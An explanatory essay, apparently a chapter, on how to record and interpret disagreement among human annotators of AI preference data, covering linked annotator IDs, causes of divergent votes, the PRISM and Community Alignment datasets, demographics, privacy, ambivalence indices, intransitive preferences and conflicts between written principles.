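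Linked labels can even show that a population is split without anyone answering the same question twice. If a vote for candour counts as 1 and a vote for silence as −1, as before, the product of each person's two votes averages 1 in the first row and 0.04 in the second. Subtracting the product of the two net leans, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, gives the covariance of people's leans on the two questions, which is 0.96 in the first row and 0 in the second. This covariance can't exceed √(τ₁τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the stable disagreement on each question. Since τ is at most 0.96 for a 60–40 vote, a covariance of 0.96 means that τ₁ and τ₂ are both 0.96.

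With 100 people, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so a bloc this large would be obvious. The calculation assumes that nothing temporary links a person's two answers, but someone in a sour mood might choose bluntness twice that afternoon and gentleness the next day. We can also conclude very little from a covariance of zero, because everyone might lean mildly towards candour, or people might hold firm views on dying parents that are unrelated to their firm views on bad novels. We would still need to repeat the questions with the same people to tell these two cases apart.

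Annotator numbers also help to catch apparent disagreement that isn't real. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied how three research assistants labelled the emotions in 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two assistants gave an emotion for 1,593 and 1,369 passages, and the third for only 184. Counting a blank as "no emotion" would make the third assistant appear to disagree with the others almost everywhere.

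Persistent rater numbers can also reveal subtler habits. In a larger dataset with 82 raters, Öhman and colleagues could separate people who use many emotion labels on everything from people who draw the line between two particular emotions in an unusual place. Vote shares preserve how often raters chose each emotion but mix these habits together. Similarly, an annotator comparing chatbot answers might always pick the longer reply. This habit is easy to spot across 200 choices recorded under the same number, but not from any single choice.

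### What annotators disagree about

Knowing that the same 40 people chose silence doesn't explain why they did. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to sort real preference data by cause. It uses two datasets built mostly from real requests to chatbots. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four annotators, who could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers had to restore them.

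A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. This definition covered 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A stricter definition, which required a significant preference on each side, covered 11% and 15%.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and listed ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

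| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Two valid readings of a request to pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Different headings and lists in a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14% | 22% |
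| Complexity | How much physics to assume when explaining Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help with a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of objecting to a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
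| Errors | A mistake that some annotators miss or mind less | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Developers already knew that annotators favour longer answers on average, but that average evidently hides many people who would prefer the 53-word one.

These are hand counts on samples of roughly a hundred pairs per dataset, so a figure such as 38% could easily be ten points out. Three of the researchers checked the list by independently labelling 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when they had to name exactly the same set of causes, and 0.68 and 0.62 with credit for partial matches. That is reasonable for a judgement of this kind, but the three inferred the causes from the text of the answers and didn't ask the annotators why they had disagreed.

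Still, only a very large error would overturn the main finding that split votes in general chat data usually concern an answer's length, its layout or what the user was asking for. Safety, the cause closest to a dispute about values, contributed to 16% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, or about 6% of all its pairs, and didn't appear in the HelpSteer2 sample. These results depend heavily on which requests a dataset contains, and would be very different for a service for bereaved families.

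So a split vote is not by itself a conflict of values, although the two are easy to confuse. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. A chatbot that makes this mistake might respond to a dispute over the length of its answers by explaining that reasonable people differ, which makes the answer longer for everybody. It would do better to let users set the length they want, and to ask what they mean when a request is unclear.

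The table could also understate how often values are involved. Someone may prefer the short reply about the parent because the long one lectures, and a researcher reading the pair afterwards might well attribute that preference to length.

### Two datasets that keep track of people

PRISM, the dataset behind the earlier example about South Africa's president, was built to collect the disagreements that general chat data lacks. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Each completed a survey about their background, values and views on how an AI should behave, then had about six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on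 a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest. The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see.

Every score is linked to the rater's pseudonymous number and, through it, to their survey. Ghafouri and colleagues used those numbers in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* to look for people who had rated the same reply inconsistently. The researchers who collected the scores also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. This should remove much of the most common cause in the table above.

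Because participants wrote their own messages, PRISM seldom shows what different people think of the same pair of answers. The exceptions include a cluster of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. The researchers report that preferences still differed between people when the prompt was the same. The models are also old. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study that still uses the dataset, dates all 21 of them to 2023.

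Community Alignment, a larger dataset from Meta, fills the main gap in PRISM. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose among the same four answers. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, up from 19 in PRISM. With data like this, a developer can see how people divide on one question and whether those who agree on it also agree on the next. The dataset also records annotators' demographics, education and political stance, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026).

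Its designers had noticed a problem that recording more about annotators can't solve. If all the answers express similar values, people who disagree about values have no way to show it. The designers give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model only writes secular replies, their votes will only show which wording they prefer.

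Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how common this is by surveying 15,000 people in the same five countries and giving the same everyday requests to 21 language models. People varied widely in whether they preferred answers reflecting traditional or secular values, but the models varied much less. On average, a set of four ordinary answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, and the team used that method to generate most of the opening answers in Community Alignment.

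Values may play a small part in disagreements over ordinary chat data partly because ordinary models rarely produce answers that favor different values. A developer who finds few value conflicts in a dataset should check whether the answers differed enough in values to reveal them.

### How much demographics explain

Researchers can also record each annotator's age, sex, ethnicity, education and religion with the labels, but these details may do little to explain who is in the bloc of 40. For texts that people judged as positive or negative, Prabhakaran and colleagues found that average agreement with the majority was 0.42 among White annotators and 0.37 among Black annotators. Agreement within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.26, roughly five times the gap between the averages, so knowing an annotator's race would tell you very little about how closely that annotator agrees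 with the majority.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested this more directly in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety, and trained a language model to predict each person's ratings. One version received only the text. Another also received the person's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an arbitrary number identifying the person.

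When the test used new texts but annotators from the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Supplying both was no better than supplying the ID number alone. When the annotators were also new, demographics gave almost no benefit over the text alone. If the model had learned how, for example, older women judge politeness, demographics should have helped it predict the judgments of older women who weren't in the training data.

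The improvement from demographics came mostly from the model learning about individuals. Some people have a combination of the four traits that nobody else in the data shares, so the traits identify them and the model can learn their habits. The improvement was large for these people and negligible for those with a common profile.

Other studies have found demographics more useful. Orlikowski and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than annotator ID numbers did, but they don't claim to know why the results differ. Xu and Jurgens conclude that the importance of group differences depends on the task. The differences matter more in judging toxic language, where people's experience of being a target varies, and much less in judging whether two words have similar meanings. Even for offensive language, they cite work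 in which moral values had a stronger influence than geography or culture.

Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, looked for a better predictor of people's judgments than demographics in what they reveal about themselves online. They used a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and others judge who was in the wrong, a task fairly similar to the diagnosis question. A model predicted each person's verdict from that person's other comments. Its accuracy was 71.4% with five comments on similar situations and 67.1% with five comments picked at random. Sorting the comments into demographics, experiences, attitudes and relationships did not improve on drawing from all of them. These results are not very strong, because about 70% of all verdicts were the same and always guessing that verdict would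 have been nearly as accurate.

The amount of disagreement about an item may matter more than who is judging it. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that disagreement among annotators was by far the strongest predictor of whether a language model would agree with a given annotator, ahead of the annotator's gender, race or education.

Most of this evidence comes from people rating short texts, and comparisons of chatbot answers might behave differently. In PRISM, demographics were somewhat related to what people chose to talk about. Kirk and colleagues tested for links between participants' traits and topics, and 11% were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. Even so, most clusters of similar prompts came from demographically mixed groups.

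Demographics are more useful for checking who loses from a decision than for predicting how an individual will vote. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting small groups pick one language model for everyone. In the American data, 100 randomly drawn white participants appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than 100 representative participants did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. Kirk and colleagues could see this only because they had information about participants' backgrounds.

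### Unusual people are harder to predict

Even when everyone's labels are kept, a model may learn better from some annotators than from others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 algorithms predicted individual annotators' held-out ratings across 46 datasets. They gave each annotator a disagreement score, the average share of other annotators who rated the same text differently.

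Annotators with higher disagreement scores were harder to predict. Each standard deviation increase in the score raised the squared error by 2.5% of its maximum possible value (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 3.3%). On a scale from 0 to 100, if a model was typically wrong by 20 points about an annotator with an average score, it would be wrong by about 25 points about one whose score was a standard deviation higher. The pattern held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

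They had also expected people who supplied few ratings to be harder to predict, but the estimated effect was close to zero. Collecting more labels from the people who chose silence may therefore not be enough for a model to predict them well.

The finding has two possible explanations, which call for different responses. Algorithms that learn partly from other people's answers will tend to shift their predictions towards the crowd's, which is unfair to someone with firm and unusual views. The disagreement score is also high for people who click at random, whose answers no algorithm could predict. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but repeating some of the questions would.

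Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that developers who want accurate models should focus on guidelines that increase agreement among annotators. This would probably work, but if the annotators were disagreeing about something real, the model becomes more accurate because the developer has discouraged them from expressing their disagreement.

The wider literature has no agreed definition of a good result. Xu and Jurgens find that researchers increasingly train models to predict the whole spread of labels, often with methods that share information across annotators while preserving some of their individual differences. They also find that models don't adequately account for disagreement caused by unclear texts and badly designed tasks. Fairness studies mostly describe which groups a model predicts less well, without arguing for a standard it should meet.

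### Some labels are wrong

A reasonable worry about perspectivism is that it treats annotators' mistakes, such as overlooking a false statement, as if they were perspectives. Errors contributed to 14% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Keeping individual labels makes such mistakes easier to find. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates each annotator's error rate, but it requires a record of which labels came from the same person. A developer who stores each label with an annotator ID can still use this method, or take a majority vote, on questions that have a right answer. Storing only the majority vote discards the individual labels the method needs.

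On questions without an agreed answer, the same method is dangerous because it would count being outvoted against the 40 people who chose silence. One alternative is to judge how careful people are by their answers to clear factual questions, such as who is president of South Africa, and then accept the careful people's answers about dying parents. This won't catch someone who knows the facts but answers the harder questions carelessly.

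### When one rule is needed

For some tasks, the developer doesn't want a range of opinions. A company that has decided its chatbot must never give medical doses to children needs all its annotators to apply that rule, even those who think it too strict. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes descriptive instructions, under which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive ones, under which they apply a view that somebody else has written down.

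They tested the difference by having 60 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?". Another used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A third made the same judgment with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
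|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group's instructions resemble those of many real projects. Its members knew they were supposed to apply a standard, but the definition left so much open that they seem to have fallen back on their own views. A developer who gives annotators a page of general advice about "helpfulness" may likewise get labels that neither represent people's opinions properly nor follow a consistent policy. Röttger and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whether the data is meant to represent opinions or to follow a policy.

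The experiment also shows that instructions can produce agreement between people who still hold different views. Suppose new instructions turn the 60–40 vote on the diagnosis question into 95–5. If the new instructions only made the task clearer, the original split was probably a misunderstanding of the kind described earlier. But if they told annotators to prefer candour, those who switched were following instructions and may not have changed their opinion of the advice.

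Prescriptive instructions leave a conflict of values for whoever writes the guidelines to settle. One advantage over a majority vote among anonymous contractors is that outsiders can read the rule and object to it. Röttger and colleagues warn that the rule may ignore minority views if the people affected had no part in writing it. They add that no guidelines cover every case, so some personal judgement always remains.

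### Stereotypes

Suppose 55% of religious annotators and 35% of the others choose silence on the diagnosis question. A chatbot that recommended silence to every religious user would be wrong about 45% of them. Xu and Jurgens caution against this ecological fallacy, which is treating a fact about a group as a fact about each member. Orlikowski and colleagues describe a related failure in language models, which often give a uniform opinion when asked to answer as a member of some group.

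The obvious remedy is to ask users or learn from their own choices, and to keep group labels for checking whether a system serves some people worse than others. Lowmanstone and colleagues avoided demographic data because they were concerned about using it to predict behaviour, but a developer who never collects it can't run that check. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend including it where this can be done responsibly. Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words or decline to answer. They also asked participants to write a few sentences about what matters to them, which may be a better guide to a person's view of candour than their age.

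### Privacy

Linked labels are more sensitive than they look. Unique combinations of just four traits (age, gender, race and education) helped the model of Orlikowski and colleagues recognise individuals, and could help a coworker do the same. PRISM contains conversations about abortion, religion and family trouble. Its creators replaced names with codes, searched the text for personal details and forbade users of the data to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain.

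Leaving out demographics helps protect annotators' privacy. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) models annotators in eight public datasets from their ID numbers and labels, and presents this as a way to respect people's preferences while protecting their personal information. The protection isn't complete, because a few hundred choices about politics and religion could reveal a good deal about a person, even one identified only by a number. Another precaution is to collect only what the task needs. The published *dopanim* dataset (2024), a collection of animal pictures labelled by 20 people, includes only task-related information about them, in line with European data protection law.

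Complete anonymity has a drawback for annotators too, because they can't withdraw their answers later if nobody can tell which ones are theirs. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting this kind of work, describes a dataset of its researchers' own in which they deliberately kept no link between people and their answers. They had to warn annotators that withdrawal would be impossible.

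## Measuring conflict between criteria within one person

Repeating the question or adding a "neither" button can't distinguish the nurse, who is torn between honesty and kindness, from an annotator who slightly prefers honesty and doesn't much care. Psychologists who study attitudes faced the same problem long before AI developers did, and they dealt with it by asking two questions instead of one.

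### Two ratings instead of one

Since the late 1920s, most attitude researchers have used a single scale that runs from negative to positive, with neutral in the middle. Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, illustrate the drawback with Hamlet, who both longs for death and dreads it. Hamlet might tick "neutral" on such a scale, and so might someone who had never thought about death. Researchers call Hamlet's state ambivalence, which means holding positive and negative evaluations of the same thing at once.

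In 1972 Kaplan proposed splitting the scale in two, so that people rate the good side of something while ignoring the bad, then do the reverse. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, used such questions about an imaginary person. Respondents had to consider "only the positive beliefs and feelings the person causes in you" and rate how positive these were, from "not at all" to "very". A second question asked the same about the negative ones.

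If P is the positive rating and N the negative one, Kaplan's measure of ambivalence is (P + N) − |P − N|. This always equals twice the weaker rating, so the stronger side makes no difference. Someone with ratings of 5 and 1 scores 2, as does someone with ratings of 1 and 1. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin published an alternative in 1995 that takes both sides into account:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

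The first term is larger when the person's reactions are stronger, and the second subtracts more when they are more unequal. Let P be the strength of the case for candour and N the strength of the case for silence. The nurse might rate these 5 and 4, giving an index of 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. The annotator with a faint leaning might rate them 1 and 0, giving 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A single scale would have recorded only the difference between the two ratings, which is 1 in both cases.

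A developer should store both ratings, not only the index, because the index can also give different cases the same value. It is 0 both for someone who sees no case for either reply and for someone who gives ratings of 3 and 1.

### Do people with high scores feel torn?

Riketta tested whether such indices respond to real conflict. Each of 100 German students read four adjectives about a fictitious fellow student, such as "honest", "helpful" or "vengeful". The number of negative adjectives ranged from zero to four, depending on the group. As expected, the index of Thompson and colleagues was highest when two adjectives were positive and two were negative, about 1.15 standard deviations higher than when all four were positive.

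The students also reported directly how mixed their feelings were. Their answers correlated at 0.62 with Thompson and colleagues' 1995 index, 0.57 with Kaplan's, and 0.45 with a third measure that multiplies the two ratings. Priester and Petty report that the same three correlations were 0.40, 0.32 and 0.21 in Thompson and colleagues' earlier data. The order is the same in both studies, which is a reason to prefer the 1995 index, but even a correlation of 0.62 accounts for only about 38% of the variation in how torn people say they feel.

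Some of the gap is probably measurement error, since one rating per side is crude. Some of it may be real, because a doctor can see strong reasons for both candour and silence and have decided years ago which counts for more. The index also rises in a straight line as the weaker side gets stronger, whereas Priester and Petty found that the first few reasons against a person's main view add more to the feeling of conflict than later ones.

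A developer could more simply ask annotators whether they feel torn. Their answers wouldn't show what they are torn between, though, and Priester and Petty point out that researchers who ask this question often don't check whether opposing evaluations underlie the answers. Using both methods on a sample of questions would show how closely their results agree.

Repeating the comparison is a poorer way to measure conflict. We might expect ambivalent people to change their answers more often, but *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol) describes the support for this as mixed.

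### Criteria as voters

We can also think of honesty and kindness as two voters whose rankings the nurse has to combine. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) compares a person who ranks the options differently by each criterion to a committee that has to turn its members' rankings into one decision. If the comparison holds, the paradoxes of voting should also appear in individuals.

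The mathematician Kenneth May looked for one in an experiment that he published in 1954. He asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical people to marry, whom he described as follows:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. Anyone who always chooses the option that wins on most criteria will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Seventeen students had circular preferences, all in this direction. The other 45 gave consistent orderings, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

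Two of the eight possible ways to answer three paired choices are cycles, so 62 people choosing at random would produce 15 or 16 cycles, close to the 17 observed. But random cycles would go in both directions about equally often. The chance that all 17 would go the same way is about 1 in 65,000, so guessing is a very poor explanation. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, went further and argued that in many economic situations no utility scale can represent people's preferences even approximately. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from an informal experiment with hypothetical choices, in which nearly three quarters of the students were consistent.

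Three equal groups of voters produced the same cycle earlier. Pooled votes would not show whether the cycle came from disagreement between people or conflict within them. If each vote were labeled with an annotator number, the developer could find out by checking whether any individual's choices form a cycle.

However, a cycle doesn't prove that anyone felt torn, because people can produce one by calmly following a rule. Suppose a guideline tells annotators to choose the more accurate reply, but to go by style when the accuracy scores are less than three points apart. Three replies score 60, 62 and 64 for accuracy, and the less accurate a reply is, the better it is written. The first beats the second on style, the second beats the third on style, and the third beats the first on accuracy. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a rule of this form for hiring staff, and report that the psychologist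 Amos Tversky could predict the cycles of people who seemed to use such a rule.

Most preference data offer only two answers, which rules out cycles, but a person's criteria can still fail to settle which answer is better. *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* describes a voter who compares candidates X and Y on five criteria in each of three policy areas, making 15 judgements. If the voter adds up the areas for each criterion, X does better on three of the five criteria, but if the voter adds up the same judgements by area, Y does better in all three areas. Nurmi concludes that it can be quite reasonable for such a voter to have no overall preference. An annotator who checks each paragraph of a long reply against several standards could face the same conflict.

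### When a small improvement settles nothing

Having no overall preference in this sense is different from finding two answers equally good, and philosophers have a test for the difference. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang describes someone who compares a cup of coffee with a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better. If the two were equally good, any tea that tasted better than the original would also have to taste better than the coffee. But the person may well prefer a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea to the original and still not prefer it to the coffee. In that case, the coffee and the original tea were not equally good.

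Some philosophers infer that the two drinks can't be compared, but Chang disagrees. She starts with Talentlessi, a hopeless painter who is plainly less creative than Mozart. A series of small improvements could make Talentlessi as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks no small improvement could make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Since neither is more creative and they are not exactly equal, she says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. A critic can reject the premise about small improvements, which resembles the claim that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap.

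Another reply is that one of the drinks may really be better, but the person is uncertain which. A small improvement to one would then leave them just as unsure. Chang answers that people have special authority about how things taste to them, so it is odd to suppose that they don't know. This answer works less well for the nurse, who is judging what is best for a family she has never met. She may favour candour if the parent would want to know and silence otherwise, and the user hasn't told her whether the parent would.

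A developer doesn't need to settle whether parity exists. It does matter whether a missing fact would resolve the choice, because a chatbot should ask for the fact if it would and explain the trade-off if it wouldn't. A labelling procedure could find out in four steps:

1. Show the two replies with a "no preference" button, and continue with the people who press it.
2. Make a slightly better version of each reply, for example by adding the number of a support line for families, and check that annotators prefer it to the original.
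3. Some days later, ask the same people to compare the improved candid reply with the original silent one, and the original candid reply with the improved silent one.
4. If they still can't choose, add a fact to the user's question, such as "My mother has always said she would want to know", and ask again.

Someone who found the replies equally good should choose the improved one both times in step 3. Someone who still can't choose in either comparison is torn or lacks information, and step 4 distinguishes the two cases. Choosing the improved candid reply but not the improved silent one suggests a slight preference for candour that the button did not record.

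The improvement has to be large enough to notice, or people who are indifferent will keep pressing "no preference" and look torn. It has to be too small to outweigh a serious reason, or it may win over the nurse as well. People also have to believe it is an improvement under every criterion that matters to them, so a support line is a better choice than a franker opening sentence.

With the Bradley-Terry model, a developer can run the same test using two buttons and no returning annotators. Suppose people prefer the improved candid reply to the original one 95% of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1. In a mild consensus, the original candid reply beats silence at odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60% of the time. If the odds multiply, the improved reply must beat silence at 28.5 to 1, or 97% of the time. If 80 people were guessing because they found the replies equally good, the figure would be about 96%.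 But if it stays near 60%, the two original replies were not just close together on one scale of quality. Either the population is split, which the developer can detect with repeats, or people found the replies hard to weigh against each other. A figure near 60% could also reflect uncertainty, so the developer would still need step 4.

### Checking answers against a list of principles

Instead of testing whether a person is torn, a developer can look for pairs of answers on which recognised standards pull in different directions. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, did this with 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". They came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew a chatbot's principles from the public. For each principle, the model GPT-4o judged which of two answers followed it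 better, and it could also say neither. Every pair of answers then falls under one of three headings:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other answer.
- Conflict: at least one principle favours each answer.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

Consensus is therefore a weaker condition than it sounds. One principle in favour and 20 with nothing to say are enough.

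The researchers applied this to 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets of human choices that developers use for safety training. They found conflict in about 15% to 20% of pairs. In one case, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. One reply asks whether the user understands how belief might be good for the friend, and the other asks how the user would like to persuade the friend. GPT-4o judged the first reply better on balancing both sides and avoiding harm, and the second better on helpfulness and obedience. The annotator chose the first.

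Choices like that one show which principle annotators put first. Suppose helpfulness and avoiding harm favour different answers in 50 pairs, and annotators choose the less harmful answer in 40. Avoiding harm then wins 80% of the time, a figure the researchers call its supremacy over helpfulness. They fit the Bradley-Terry model's logistic formula to these win rates, with principles in place of answers, to give each principle a single priority score. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest priority, though no principle won every conflict. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech had the lowest, which is unsurprising in data that Anthropic collected to reduce harm.

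Developers can also use the priorities to check whether a trained model resolves conflicts as people do. The researchers trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, and both ordered the principles fairly similarly to the annotators. Their distances from the annotators' order were 14% and 21%, where 0% is the same order and 100% is the reverse. The researchers then used those reward models to train language models, whose distances were 71% and 44%, no better than before training.

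A pooled preference conceals all of this. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, adds that the annotator may not have decided which principle should take priority. That decision could have come from the instructions, a tie-breaking rule or the way the developer combined the votes, and nobody can recover it from the final labels.

### A model as the judge of each principle

When there was a consensus among the principles, annotators still chose the answer that the principles opposed in 28.9% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Random choice would give 50%. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary and compare current practice to a kangaroo court.

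That conclusion depends on GPT-4o's verdicts being right. An annotator who goes against them may have been careless, may have cared about something outside the 21 principles, such as a factual mistake, or may have read a principle differently from the model. Other models also disagreed with GPT-4o. When the researchers asked chatbots which answer was better overall, DeepSeek-V3 went against the consensus in 15.6% of HH-RLHF cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3%. GPT-4o did so in fewer than 1%, because the consensus came from its own verdicts. The researchers acknowledge the problem and note that deciding whether a reply follows even one principle like "reject cruelty" can take judgement.

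As a precaution, GPT-4o was given each pair in both orders, and the few cases in which the order changed its verdict were dropped. This removes one known bias but can't reveal errors that the model makes consistently.

A single mistaken verdict can turn a consensus into a conflict, so even a low error rate can substantially inflate the conflict rate. Suppose only one principle bears on a pair of answers, and GPT-4o has an independent 1% chance of wrongly favouring the other answer on each of the remaining 20. These errors would produce false conflicts on 18% of such pairs, which is about as high as the rate the researchers found. Their conflicts aren't necessarily all errors, but counting conflicts this way requires very accurate verdicts. One of their published examples looks doubtful. A user remarks that some people will always be rich and others poor. Five principles, including human equality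 and human rights, favour one reply, and "avoid professional advice" favours the other, although neither reply gives any professional advice.

A developer could have people judge a few hundred of the same verdicts and report how often they agree with the model on each principle. Counting a conflict only when there is a clear difference on both sides would also help. Even then, written principles may conflict without any conflict in the annotator's mind. The annotator of the atheism question, for example, may never have thought about obedience.

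### Labels for each criterion

In PKU-SafeRLHF, some of this information comes from people. Annotators said separately which answer was more helpful and which was safer. A version of the dataset also has a single overall preference, which can be compared with each criterion. By the same measure of distance, the order of priorities behind the overall choices was 25.6% away from the order behind the helpfulness labels and 32.1% away from the one behind the safety labels. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that people put helpfulness first, but the gap is only slightly larger than its standard error.

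Under the dataset's rules, an answer that is free of risk in all 19 harm categories must rank as safer than one that isn't. This makes the safety label more consistent, but it limits what the label can express and moves part of the judgement from the annotators to whoever wrote the categories.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) extend the method to many more values in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They started from 66 values in Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Following the procedure of Buyl and colleagues, they searched six public preference datasets for pairs in which one answer was clearly better by a given value. They could assemble 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, but the other 17 were too rare. Studying conflicts that involve those 17 will require new data.

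Each pair in that project served as an example of one value, so the resulting sets don't show which other values conflicted with it. The results also suggest that criteria with different names may not be independent. Training a model to follow one value also changed its behaviour on others, and the similarity of the written descriptions hardly predicted how (a correlation of 0.05).

Labels that only name the better answer under each criterion also don't show whether the person giving them is conflicted. Practically everyone would say that the candid reply about the parent is more honest and the gentle one is kinder, including the nurse and someone who doesn't much care which reply the user gets. These labels show that the criteria favor different answers, but finding out whether a person feels that conflict requires asking how much each difference matters to them.

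### Signs of indecision in reading

The way annotators read may reveal some of this conflict without extra questions. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. Readers had to move the mouse over the blurred text to reveal the words, so the researchers could see what each person read, in what order and for how long.

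People who disagreed with each other about a pair of answers went back and forth between the two more often than people who agreed. They also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, and moved between the sections of the page slightly more often. Rereading in general, however, was more common among people who agreed. Readers most often went back to the answer they ended up choosing, which looks more like a final check than hesitation.

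The researchers interpret the back-and-forth reading as indecision. This is plausible and fits the kidney study, in which people who decided more slowly contradicted themselves a little more. But nobody asked these readers whether they felt torn, and people may also go back and forth because the answers are confusing or because they are being careful. The differences are also far too small to classify a single annotator. Reading records are more useful for choosing where to ask further questions. If people disagree about a pair but read straight through it, a split population is more likely. If they go back and forth a lot, that is a reason to collect separate ratings.

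Collecting the records by mouse tracking slows people down. In a pilot survey, 20 of 68 participants mentioned the tracking, and seven of those comments were negative. The researchers recommend paying annotators for the extra time.

### Rating honesty and kindness

For the diagnosis question, the form could first ask which reply is better. It could then ask, "Thinking only about honesty, which reply is better, and how much does that matter here?" and repeat the question for kindness. Annotators would rate how much each difference matters from 0 to 5. If honesty favours candour and kindness favours silence, the two ratings are P and N in the formula above.

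The table uses invented ratings to show what the four explanations of the 60–40 vote would look like.

| What lies behind the 60% | Case for candour | Case for silence | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild consensus: all 100 people | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Conflict between criteria: all 100 people | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Split population: the 60 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Split population: the 40 | 0 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Forced guess: the 20 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 |
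| Forced guess: the 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows had the same net lean, stable disagreement and undecided share, but here they are four points apart. The ratings also distinguish a nurse who agonises every time but always chooses honesty (5 and 4) from a colleague who has never seen any case for silence (5 and 0).

The developer has to calculate the index for each person before averaging. In the split population, the average rating is 3 for candour and 2 for silence. Putting those averages into the formula gives an index of 1.5, which would make the population look moderately torn even though nobody in it is.

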